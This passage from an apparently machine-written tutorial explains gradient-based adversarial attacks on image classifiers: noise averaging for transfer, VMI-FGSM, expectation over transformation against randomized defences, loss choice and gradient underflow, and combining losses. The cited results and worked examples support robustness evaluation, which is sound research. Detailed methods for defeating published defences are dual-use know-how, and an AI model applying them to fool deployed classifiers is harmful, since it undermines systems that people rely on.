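The first term rises steadily across the allowed range. The second is a fine ripple with a wavelength of about 0.013, a tenth as high as the first term but up to five times as steep. Near the original value, the slope of the loss is roughly 2 + 10 cos(500δ), which ranges from −8 to 12 and is negative 44% of the time. An attack with short steps climbs to the nearest small peak and stays there, and a random start only changes which peak it reaches.

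Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies a wave sin(ωδ) by exp(−ω²σ²/2), so it shrinks fast waves far more than slow ones.

| Noise σ | Slope of the broad term at δ = 0 | Steepest slope of the ripple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.002 | 2.00 | 6.07 |
| 0.005 | 2.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At σ = 0.005, the smoothed slope near the original value is always positive, so the attack moves in the right direction. At σ = 0.3, the noise flattens the useful slope as well.

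The table assumes infinitely many draws. At σ = 0.005, one noisy slope typically differs from the smoothed slope by about 7, and the mean of m noisy slopes differs by about 7/√m. One draw therefore gives the wrong sign about 44% of the time, which is no better than using no noise. Averaging 20 draws reduces this to about 10%, and averaging 100 reduces it to below 1%. At σ = 0.3, the attack would need about 100,000 draws to make the sampling error as small as the smoothed slope.

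### Noise averaging and transfer

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used this estimator in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial examples that transfer better. They reasoned that the losses of two accurate models should have a similar broad shape, but that each has its own small fluctuations. Averaging removes the first model's fluctuations and leaves the part that the second model is likely to share.

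To check this, they computed averaged gradients on one ImageNet network and compared them with the gradients of another. Averaging increased the cosine similarity, and a larger m increased it further. For one image, they also split a ResNet-34's gradient into the part along the averaged gradient and the remainder. A small step along either part fooled the ResNet-34. A small step along the averaged gradient also fooled a DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

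The next experiment compared two attacks that each used 100 gradients per image, at a budget of 15 brightness levels out of 255. The plain attack took 100 steps, while the averaged attack took five, with 20 noisy copies per step and σ = 15 levels. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that fooled the second network.

| Made on → tested on | Plain | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
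| ResNet-152 → VGG-13 | 47.7% | 71.1% |
| VGG-13 → ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 → VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The attacks also differ in their number of steps, and a long run could fit the first network too closely. Another experiment in the paper makes this explanation unlikely. In attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, five plain steps reached 58.7%, compared with 62.2% for 100 plain steps and 82.2% for five averaged ones. The experiments used different random sets of images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

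Averaging improves transfer even in a single-step attack, where R+FGSM's random step had weakened it. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues raised FGSM's transfer rate from a ResNet-20 to a DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0% by averaging 100 gradients. The averaged attack cancels much of the first network's ripple and uses its whole budget on the gradient step, whereas R+FGSM uses part of its budget on the random step and then takes its gradient at a single noisy point, which leaves the ripple undiminished.

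The method needs a source model whose loss has a similar overall shape to the target model's. Multi-step attacks computed on LeNet, a small network with 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, had a transfer rate to ResNet-20 of 30.8% without averaging and 31.7% with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's decision boundary differs too much from those of more accurate networks.

The amount of noise also needs tuning. In single-step attacks on ImageNet, the best σ was about 15 levels for adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 and about 20 for those made on DenseNet-161. As in the one-pixel example, less noise left too much ripple and more noise distorted the gradient.

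### Variance tuning

Momentum, a running sum of past gradients, also steadies the direction of an attack, but it averages along the search path instead of around each point. The two can work together. From ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, Wu and colleagues measured transfer rates of 65.6% with momentum, 73.1% with noise averaging and 86.5% with both. (The attack with momentum alone used only five gradients, against 100 for each of the others.)

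Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, built a combined method around what they call the gradient variance,

V(x) = (mean gradient at N random points near x) − (gradient at x).

Despite its name, this is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. The random points come from uniform noise of up to βε per pixel. With v₀ = 0 and g₀ = 0, each step of the attack, VMI-FGSM, does the following:

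1. Compute the gradient at the current point xₜ and add the correction vₜ from the previous step.
2. Divide the result by the sum of its absolute entries and add it to μgₜ, which gives gₜ₊₁.
3. Compute the next correction, vₜ₊₁ = V(xₜ).
4. Move to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), with α = ε/T for a run of T steps.

Adding a correction from the previous point looks odd, but the momentum sum explains it. Wang and He set μ = 1, so nothing in the sum decays. If we ignore the division in step 2, each correction subtracts the raw gradient that the previous step had added and puts the averaged one in its place. What remains is

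gₜ₊₁ = (gradient at xₜ) + (averaged gradients around x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

By the tenth step, the sum contains nine averaged gradients and one raw gradient. VMI-FGSM is therefore close to applying momentum to noise-averaged gradients, with the averaging delayed by one step.

Wang and He attacked an ordinary Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16 levels, ten steps, N = 20 and β = 1.5. MI-FGSM in the table is the same attack without the correction. The last two networks were trained with ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues' defence.

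| Tested on | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 43.6% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7% | 60.2% |
| Inception v3, three helper models | 13.1% | 32.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial training | 6.2% | 17.5% |

The white-box success rate was already at its ceiling, so the only visible gain is in transfer. VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step, or 210 per image, while MI-FGSM computes only ten per image, so this comparison doesn't equalise computation as Wu and colleagues' main one does. It still shows how much the extra gradients can improve transfer. Sampling more than 20 random points per step added little. Widening the neighbourhood beyond β = 1.5 no longer helped against ordinary networks but still helped against adversarially trained ones.

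The gains shrink when an attack already averages over something else. Wang and He added their correction to an attack that resizes, shifts and rescales the image when computing gradients. The correction raised the transfer rate to Inception v4 only from 85.4% to 88.6%. Against nine published defences, the average rate rose from 56.5% to 69.6% with one source network, but only from 85.1% to 88.9% with four.

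All of these target networks and defences predate 2021. The rates are good evidence that averaging improved transfer between models of that period, but they don't measure how often such attacks would succeed against current models.

### Attacking models that are themselves random

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined one of them, from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017). This defence rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width from 299 to 330 and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the gradient differs between them.

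An attack on such a model f(x, r), where r stands for the random choices, should look for a perturbation that works for most of them. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, therefore sets out to

maximise E[L(f(x + δ, r), y)] over δ, with the average taken over r.

At each step, the attack draws k new samples of r and averages the k gradients. The estimator is the same as before, except that the defence now determines the noise distribution. Wu and colleagues credit the method to Athalye and Sutskever, who introduced it in 2017.

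The strongest attack that the defence's developers tried left the model with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. It used a fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and its perturbations fitted those patterns too closely to work on new ones. The developers had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, counting an attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times it was tested.

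EOT can estimate the average from a sample of the 12,528 patterns, so it doesn't need to try them all. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns developers against relying on the number of random choices. It also recommends first holding the random choices fixed and attacking the resulting ordinary model. If this attack fails, it probably has a fault. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually bring the randomness back and check that the success rate starts to fall.

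Randomized models can still take longer to attack. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), attacks on 100 ImageNet images quickly reached a prediction probability of 1 on defences without randomness. On one randomized defence, they needed about 45 iterations to reach 0.6, and about 140 with twice the noise. An attack that always stops after 40 iterations would make this defence look stronger than it is.

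Averaging is sometimes unnecessary. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* adds noise to the features inside an adversarially trained network. The network's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 54.0% under 100 ordinary PGD steps and 54.6% when each step averaged 100 gradients. The paper concludes that the ordinary gradients were reliable. If PGD draws new noise at every step, the errors in its gradients also partly cancel over many steps, which would leave less for EOT to improve.

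All of this assumes that the attacker knows about the randomness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, defend CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by combining features from randomly cropped, noisy and otherwise altered copies of the image. They assume the attacker has full access to CLIP but doesn't know about the defence. Accuracy was sometimes higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which could not happen against an attacker who knew the defence, because that attacker could always submit the clean image. The results therefore don't bound how successful an attack that averages gradients over the alterations would be.

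### Errors without an attack

Counting an image as broken if any restart succeeds is sound only for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, because a random model can misclassify an image by chance.

Suppose a model errs 2% of the time on an unchanged image. It answers correctly 50 times in a row with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so it errs at least once with probability 64%. If every test image behaved this way, the measured accuracy would fall from 98% to 36% without any perturbation.

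*ME-Net* may contain a milder case. Its defence deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. With attack steps of 4/255, going from 10 to 50 restarts lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points, from 49.7% to 45.2%. The model of Mądry and colleagues, which has no randomness, lost 1.9 points. The extra loss could come from chance errors, better perturbations or both, and the paper doesn't separate them. Classifying each unchanged image 50 times would give a rough estimate of the chance errors. The estimate would probably be too low, since an attacked image that is still classified correctly is likely to be closer to the decision boundary.

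The 64% is the right figure for an attacker who can submit the image 50 times and needs only one error, but it is a poor answer to whether the image has an adversarial example nearby. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to such an attacker and often adds nothing to its robustness. It advises developers to avoid randomness where they can and, where they can't, to test a deterministic version as well.

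Drawing the noise once and reusing it for every input makes a model deterministic, so any new error must come from a new perturbation. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* suggests this for its own classifier. But the deployed model has to use the same draws, because otherwise an attack can exploit peculiarities of the tested draws that don't carry over to new ones, as happened with the fixed resizing patterns.

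The alternative is to combine many predictions into one. If the model errs on 2% of draws and takes a majority vote over ten, the chance that at least half of the votes are wrong is less than one in a million. Over 50 tries, the chance of at least one such error is about 1 in 27,000. *ME-Net* tested a vote over ten masks, and accuracy under a 40-step attack rose from 55.4% to 59.3%.

Voting helps much less when the individual predictions are nearly evenly split. The feature-noise classifier votes over 100 draws, and the paper reports that it has up to a 0.45% chance of misclassifying an image that the paper counts as correct. At that rate, 50 tries would produce at least one error 20% of the time.

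## Why the choice of loss matters

Random starts, restarts and noise averaging all help an attack search the surface of one surrogate loss. Switching to another loss changes the slopes and peaks of that surface, but not which allowed images the model misclassifies. Four losses are in common use or have recently done well in tests, and on some models the choice between them changes the measured robustness far more than restarts do.

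### The four losses

Let z₁, …, z_K be the logits for K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). Let y be the correct class and m its strongest rival, the wrong class with the highest logit. The attack maximises one of these functions:

- cross-entropy: −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))
- margin: z_m − z_y
- DLR: −(z_y − z_m) / (z_(1) − z_(3))
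- probability margin: p_m − p_y

In DLR, z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest of all the logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed DLR, short for "difference of logits ratio", in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The margin loss is older, and many papers call it the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the probability margin, the newest of the four losses, in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*.

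The margin, DLR and the probability margin are positive exactly when the model is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, so it can be higher for a correctly classified point with a probability of 0.11 for the right class than for a misclassified one with 0.49. The probability margin is about −0.01 for the first point and +0.02 for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

Each gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels, ∇z₁ to ∇z_K:

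- cross-entropy: (p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of p_i∇z_i over all wrong classes
- margin: ∇z_m − ∇z_y
- DLR: ∇z_m/b − (z_m − z_(3))∇z_y/b² − (z_y − z_m)∇z_(3)/b², where b = z_y − z_(3)
- probability margin: p_m∇z_m − p_y∇z_y + (p_y − p_m)(p₁∇z₁ + … + p_K∇z_K)

The DLR gradient has this form only while the model is still right, so that z_y is the largest logit and z_m the second.

Suppose a four-class model has the logits (4, 3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013. The table gives each loss, the weights in its gradient, and the loss after multiplying all the logits by 10.

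| Loss | Value | Weight on ∇z₁ | ∇z₂ | ∇z₃ | ∇z₄ | Value, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.362 | −0.304 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.00005 |
| Margin | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| DLR | −0.333 | −0.222 | 0.333 | −0.111 | 0 | −0.333 |
| Probability margin | −0.440 | −0.390 | 0.369 | 0.015 | 0.006 | −0.9999 |

The weights in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding, because adding the same constant to every logit changes none of the four losses. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so only the ratios between the weights matter. All four losses push the correct logit down and the strongest rival up. The margin has no effect on the other classes, while cross-entropy and the probability margin push them up slightly, and DLR pushes the third class down.

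Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes every loss except DLR. Croce and Hein designed DLR to be scale-invariant in this way because large logits can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

If a model is nearly certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and all the weights in the cross-entropy gradient are tiny. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't affect PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components. But computers can't store arbitrarily small numbers. Software normally subtracts the largest logit from all the others before taking exponentials, so a class whose logit is Δ below the top contributes exp(−Δ). When exp(−Δ) is smaller than the smallest positive number the format can hold, the computer stores zero. This is called underflow.

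In 32-bit arithmetic, which is the usual choice, a class's probability becomes exactly zero once its logit is about 103 below the top one. The limit is about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic and 744 in 64-bit. These limits are the natural logarithms of 2¹⁴⁹, 2²⁴ and 2¹⁰⁷⁴, the inverses of the smallest positive numbers in the three formats. If every other class's logit is that far below the top one, the computed gradient is zero for every pixel, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

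Part of the gradient can disappear much sooner. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are roughly 10⁻⁷ apart, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 at a gap of about 17. If the software computes the weight on the correct logit as p_y − 1, that weight becomes zero while the weights on the other logits are still positive. The gradient still directs the attack to raise the other logits, but no longer to lower the correct one.

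The ballot-reading networks had saturated in this way. A developer could also cause saturation by multiplying the logits by a large constant, which would raise the measured robustness without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein tested the reverse on neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then attacked 1,000 images with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Shrinking the logits was enough to make the attack far more effective.

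Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, measured the gap between the two largest logits for three CIFAR-10 defences. The gap never exceeded 10 for TRADES and one other defence. For the third, neural level sets, most gaps were above the 32-bit limit and many were in the thousands, so the attack would have failed even in 64-bit arithmetic.

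The choice of loss can greatly change a model's measured robustness. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one defence with 100 steps of PGD and changed only the loss. The model's accuracy was 81.30% without an attack, 79.12% under cross-entropy, 45.10% under DLR and 40.07% under the margin loss. Standard PGD, which uses cross-entropy, would therefore have made the model look almost fully robust. Its developers had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, which was only a few points too high.

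The margin did best here even though it isn't scale-invariant. Multiplying the logits by 10 also multiplies the margin's gradient by 10, but the sign step discards that factor. Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle cause masking for the margin too, but the scale would have to be large enough to push the numbers out of the computer's range. So for attacks that use signed steps, DLR's scale invariance is a smaller advantage over the margin than it first appears.

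### Rescaling the logits

The same cure can be built into cross-entropy itself. Yu and Xu's loss, MIFPE ("minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is the cross-entropy of the rescaled logits

(T/Δ) · (z₁, …, z_K), with Δ = z_(1) − z_(2) and T = 1.

Dividing the logits by the gap between the two largest puts those two exactly 1 apart. While the model classifies the input correctly, the second most likely class has e⁻¹, or 37%, of the correct class's probability, so its weight in the gradient can't vanish. The logits (4, 3, 1, 0) already have a gap of 1, so they don't change. The logits (40, 30, 10, 0) have a gap of 10, so rescaling turns them into (4, 3, 1, 0), and the attack takes the same step in both cases.

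The software has to treat Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. In a two-class model, for example, the rescaled gap is 1 at every correctly classified point, so if Δ were allowed to vary, the gradient there would be zero and the attack would have no direction to follow.

MIFPE also improves attacks on models whose logits are far from the underflow limit. In the 2025 experiments on TRADES, cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy to 55.21% and MIFPE reduced it to 53.27%. Yu and Xu attribute such gains to reducing rounding errors, which distort a gradient without making it zero. They calculated the relative error for a two-class model in 16-bit arithmetic and found it was smallest when T was about 1. When they attacked the ten-class TRADES model using different fixed values of T, the attack's strength followed a similar curve.

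Rounding is a doubtful explanation for these gains, though. Yu and Xu repeated the attack in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, and ordinary PGD gave nearly the same accuracy each time. Rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic are about 500 million times smaller than in 32-bit, so if they were weakening the attack, the extra precision should have made it stronger. Yu and Xu concluded only that higher precision isn't worth the extra computation.

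With ten classes, T also changes the exact gradient. A large T puts nearly all the upward weight on the strongest rival, while a T close to zero spreads it evenly over all nine wrong classes. A simpler explanation may be that an intermediate T is a better compromise between the two. This would also fit another of their experiments, in which the attack grew stronger as more logits took part in the gradient. But they removed logits by scaling them until they underflowed, so the versions of the attack differed in scale as well as in the number of classes.

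The 2025 paper replaces T = 1 with a value that it derives for each image at each step. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, the weight that matters most is the one on the gradient of z_(2) − z_(1). It equals

(T/Δ) · (1 − p_(1)),

where p_(1) is the top class's probability after rescaling. A larger weight makes a rounding error of a given size less important, so Yu and colleagues choose the T that maximises it. For the logits (4, 3, 1, 0), the best T is about 1.07 and the weight is 0.3042, compared with 0.3036 at T = 1. For any two-class model the best T is about 1.28. Once the attack has succeeded, the corresponding weight keeps growing with T, and the method takes the largest T at which the correct class's probability doesn't underflow, or 1 if that is larger. The paper works out targeted attacks in the same way but tests only untargeted ones.

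The exact value of T hardly matters in practice. On all 15 CIFAR-10 models tested with ℓ∞ budgets, MIFPE gave lower measured accuracy than cross-entropy, usually by two or three points and always by at least 0.45. The derived T lowered it further by at most 0.19 points, and by 0.03 or less on most models. On two ImageNet models, the derived T was slightly worse than T = 1.

Logit scaling also played a part in the reassessment of GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that weights some training examples more than others. A GAIRAT model had kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses the DLR loss. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021) disputed that result and found the model susceptible to attacks that scale the logits. A scale-invariant loss can evidently miss adversarial examples that cross-entropy finds when the logits are scaled appropriately, perhaps because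 DLR uses only three logits.

### Which rival the attack follows

An attack that ignores the other classes can miss an adversarial example, as an invented three-class model shows. Its logits are 3 for the correct class, 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The left half of the image affects only A's logit, and the right half affects only B's. Within the perturbation budget, an attack can raise A's logit to at most 2.5 and B's to at most 4, so an adversarial example exists only for class B.

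The margin loss compares the correct class with A, because A is the highest-scoring wrong class at the start. The loss has zero gradient in the right half of the image, so the attack changes only the left half and raises A's score to 2.5. The correct class still leads by 0.5, and the loss never switches to B because A remains the highest-scoring wrong class.

DLR does worse, because it moves the attack away from B, the only wrong class it could reach. B has the third-largest logit, so that logit gets a negative weight and the attack lowers it from 0 to −4. The loss rises from −0.67 to −0.07, which looks like progress, but the classifier is still right.

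Cross-entropy and the probability margin both give B a positive weight. This weight is smaller than A's, but the sign step discards its size and moves the right half of the image by the full budget. B reaches 4, and the model misclassifies the image.

In a real network most pixels affect many classes at once, so the extra weights can also do harm. At these logits, cross-entropy gives A about 2.7 times as much weight as B. If changing a pixel would raise one of them and lower the other, the attack changes it in the direction that raises B whenever the pixel's effect on B is more than 2.7 times as strong as its effect on A. That would waste part of the budget if A were the class the attack could reach. With a thousand classes, many weak rivals can together outweigh the strongest one.

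DLR has a further weakness when the second and third logits are nearly equal. For the logits (4, 1.1, 1, 0), the weights are 0.333 on the strongest rival, −0.322 on the third class and only −0.011 on the correct class, so the attack would begin by separating the two rivals and would barely lower the correct logit. Croce and Hein included the third logit to favour points where the top two classes are close together and well above the rest. That aim is sensible near the decision boundary but less sensible far from it.

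The margin loss also has a problem when one of its two logits has a much steeper gradient than the other, a condition called imbalanced gradients. Croce and Hein point out that cross-entropy remains useful against randomised defences, where one misclassification isn't enough, because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the right class.

### Two identities

The four losses are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Consider a targeted attack aimed at the strongest rival. It tries to raise log p_m, which Xie and colleagues call the targeted cross-entropy. Adding the ordinary, untargeted cross-entropy gives

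log p_m − log p_y = log(p_m/p_y) = z_m − z_y.

The probabilities of the correct class and its rival have the same denominator, which cancels when the two losses are added and leaves the margin. For the logits (4, 3, 1, 0), the targeted cross-entropy is −1.362 and the untargeted one is 0.362, so their sum is the margin of −1. The margin loss lowers the correct class's logit and raises its rival's with equal weight, and the terms for all the other classes cancel.

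The second identity follows from the rule that the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. Applied to both parts of the probability margin, this gives

∇(p_m − p_y) = p_m∇(log p_m) + p_y∇(−log p_y).

The gradient of the probability margin is the sum of the targeted cross-entropy gradient, weighted by the rival class's probability, and the untargeted cross-entropy gradient, weighted by the correct class's probability. The gradient of the logit margin is the sum of the same two gradients with equal weights.

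The gradient of the probability margin changes as the attack approaches the decision boundary. At the boundary, the true class's probability p_y equals the strongest rival's probability p_m, and the gradient is the logit margin's gradient multiplied by p_y. PGD would therefore take the same step for both losses. Further away, the other classes also have some positive weight, so the attack pushes towards many classes at first and gradually concentrates on the strongest rival.

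The weighting does not prevent saturation, however. When p_y is close to 1, the untargeted part has nearly full weight but a gradient close to zero, while the targeted part has a large gradient but a weight, p_m, close to zero. Both weighted gradients shrink in proportion to the total probability of the wrong classes. Their sum is approximately the cross-entropy gradient with the strongest rival counted twice. With the logits (40, 30, 10, 0), the weight on that rival is about 0.00009, compared with 0.369 before the multiplication by 10. When the logit gap exceeds 103, the gradient is zero in 32-bit arithmetic, as it is for cross-entropy. The probability margin would therefore be a poor choice for neural level sets unless the attacker rescaled the logits first.

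Xie and colleagues suggest that the weighted combination explains why their loss is more effective than the margin. The identities make this explanation plausible, but they don't show which weights lead to more errors, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### Comparing the losses under the same attack

Comparing losses fairly requires keeping the rest of the attack fixed. Croce and Hein did this for three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using 100 steps and five restarts. Under APGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, however, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR, while DLR was at most 5 points weaker than the margin loss. For models trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the choice of loss made little difference.

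Xie and colleagues added the probability margin and tested 29 newer models from the top of RobustBench's rankings. They ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss. The table gives robust accuracy for six of these models. A "mixture" combines the outputs of more than one classifier.

| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixture | 74.96% | 69.55% | 69.52% | 69.49% |
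| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 68.63% | 68.49% | 67.83% | 67.08% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19% | 43.93% | 43.90% | 43.66% |
| ImageNet, mixture | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-S | 52.69% | 52.72% | 51.94% | 50.38% |
| ImageNet, RaWideResNet-101-2 | 51.02% | 51.65% | 51.22% | 49.67% |

The probability margin gave the lowest accuracy on all 29 models, 0.03 to 1.56 points below the best of the other three losses. The gap was largest on ImageNet, where it exceeded one point on ten of the 11 models. On six of the models, Xie and colleagues also replaced signed steps with the Adam optimiser, which made every attack weaker but left the probability margin ahead of the other three losses. Changing the weight on p_m from 1 to other values between 0.5 and 1.5 moved the measured accuracy by only about half a point.

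They suggest that the lead grows with the number of classes, and the probability margin does use all the logits, while the margin and DLR use two or three. DLR's results also seem to fit, since it was stronger than cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR models but weaker on eight of the 11 ImageNet models. But the number of classes can't be the whole reason. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared the two losses under APGD on a model for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. DLR was stronger by almost five points (32.52% against 37.43%). The ImageNet models also differ from the others in architecture and training, and either could affect which loss works best.

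The two papers agree closely where they overlap. On the same CIFAR-10 network, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 70.28% with cross-entropy and 68.23% with DLR, and Xie and colleagues measured 70.19% and 68.17%. Differences of a few tenths of a point between losses can therefore be real, but the 0.03-point difference on the CIFAR-10 mixture is too small to mean much.

The probability margin leads only among these four losses. Xie and colleagues also ran the same PGD attack with MIFPE, which beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. (Their complete Probability Margin Attack, which changes the loss during the run, does better than either.) The exception was the ImageNet mixture, where MIFPE left 62.53% accuracy and the probability margin 59.20%. Cross-entropy also had its worst ImageNet result on this model. Rescaling removed less than two thirds of cross-entropy's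 deficit there, so the scale of the logits can't be the only cause.

Whether cross-entropy or the margin is the stronger loss also depends on the model. On the ImageNet mixture, the margin left 7.8 points less accuracy than cross-entropy, while on RaWideResNet-101-2 cross-entropy left 0.2 points less than the margin. Yu and colleagues found larger gaps in cross-entropy's favour on two older CIFAR-10 defences. On a model from MMA training, cross-entropy left 47.69% accuracy and the margin 48.66%, and on one from YOPO they left 46.05% and 47.02%. Antoniou and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that no loss is best for every model, and the later comparisons don't contradict this. An evaluator who picks one loss in advance can't tell from its result alone whether another would have made the model misclassify more images.

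## Combining losses within one attack

Since no single loss is best for every model, an attack can use several. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) allows the loss to change from one restart to the next. A loss combination instead combines the losses or switches between them within a single run, so it can use the same number of gradients as an ordinary attack.

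### Sums, random switching and stages

The most obvious combination is a weighted sum of two losses,

γ · L₁ + (1 − γ) · L₂, with γ between 0 and 1.

Both losses depend on the same logits, so each step still needs only one gradient computation. The weight γ is hard to choose because the scale of a model's logits affects the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin differently. A weight that balances the two losses on one model may let one dominate on another. Signed steps make this worse, because at a pixel where the two gradients have opposite signs, the larger one sets the step's direction and the smaller one has no effect.

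An attack could instead pick one of the losses at random before each step. The relative size of the gradients then doesn't matter, because each step uses the sign of only one gradient. But pixels where the gradients have opposite signs tend to move back and forth, which wastes some of the steps.

The third way is to use the losses in successive stages. Antoniou and colleagues divide a run of T steps into K equal parts, with loss L₁ for the first T/K steps, L₂ for the next T/K, and so on. Each stage starts where the previous one stopped. With 100 steps and two losses, the attack might take 50 steps on cross-entropy and then 50 on the margin loss.

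Each stage therefore sets the starting point for the next. Uniform noise barely changes a network's output, whereas 50 steps on cross-entropy usually make the model much less confident in the right class and may change which wrong class comes second. In that case, the margin loss starts by comparing the right class with a different wrong class than it would have from the original image. The box stays centred on the original image, so all stages share one perturbation budget.

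*MOS-Attack* (2025) takes a more elaborate approach, optimising a small set of adversarial examples for several surrogate losses together.

### A two-dimensional example

Antoniou and colleagues illustrate the idea with an input of two numbers and a linear classifier with three classes:

z₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂

z₂ = x₁ − 0.01x₂

z₃ = −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

The input (−0.45, −0.8) gives the logits (0.105, −0.442, −0.488), and class 1 is correct. The attack may move the input by a straight-line distance of at most ε. Each step moves the point 2ε along the gradient, and the projection then brings it back to the edge of the circle of radius ε around the input.

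The paper sets ε = 0.4, but with these numbers no adversarial example lies within that distance. The attack must close a gap of 0.593 to reach class 3, and z₃ − z₁ grows by at most 1.185 per unit of distance, so the boundary with class 3 is 0.50 away. The boundary with class 2 is 0.72 away. With ε = 0.6, the attack can reach class 3 but not class 2.

The margin loss compares class 1 with the highest-scoring other class, which is class 2 at the start. The gradient of z₂ − z₁ is (0.70, 0.29), with length 0.758, so moving 0.6 in that direction raises z₂ − z₁ by 0.455, less than the 0.547 the attack needs. Class 2 still has the highest score among the other classes at the edge of the circle, so the gradient doesn't change and every later step returns to the same point.

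Cross-entropy weights each rival by its probability, and these are nearly equal here, at 0.271 for class 2 and 0.259 for class 3. The gradient is

0.271 · (0.70, 0.29) + 0.259 · (−0.55, 1.05) = (0.047, 0.351).

The two rivals pull x₁ in opposite directions and x₂ in the same direction, so the attack mostly raises x₂, which favours class 3.

| Attack so far | Change to the input | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
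| None | (0, 0) | 0.105 | −0.442 | −0.488 |
| Margin, one step or more | (0.554, 0.230) | 0.202 | 0.110 | −0.454 |
| Cross-entropy, one step | (0.080, 0.595) | −0.049 | −0.368 | −0.062 |
| Cross-entropy, two steps | (0.016, 0.600) | −0.070 | −0.432 | −0.042 |
| Cross-entropy, one step, then margin, one step | (−0.166, 0.577) | −0.118 | −0.614 | −0.014 |

After one cross-entropy step, the classifier still classifies the input correctly, by 0.012, but class 3 has become the strongest rival. If the attack now switches to the margin loss, the next step targets class 3 and causes an error. The margin loss failed from the original input only because it initially targeted the wrong rival.

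The opposite order also works here, since cross-entropy reaches class 3 in four steps from the point where the margin loss gets stuck. Random switching would almost certainly succeed in a run of 50 steps, because two consecutive cross-entropy steps are enough to make class 3 the strongest rival. However, an equally weighted sum of the two losses fails. At the start, the margin loss's gradient is about twice as long as cross-entropy's, so the sum moves the attack towards class 2, where it stops with that class's logit still 0.11 below the correct class's.

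### The test on 25 models

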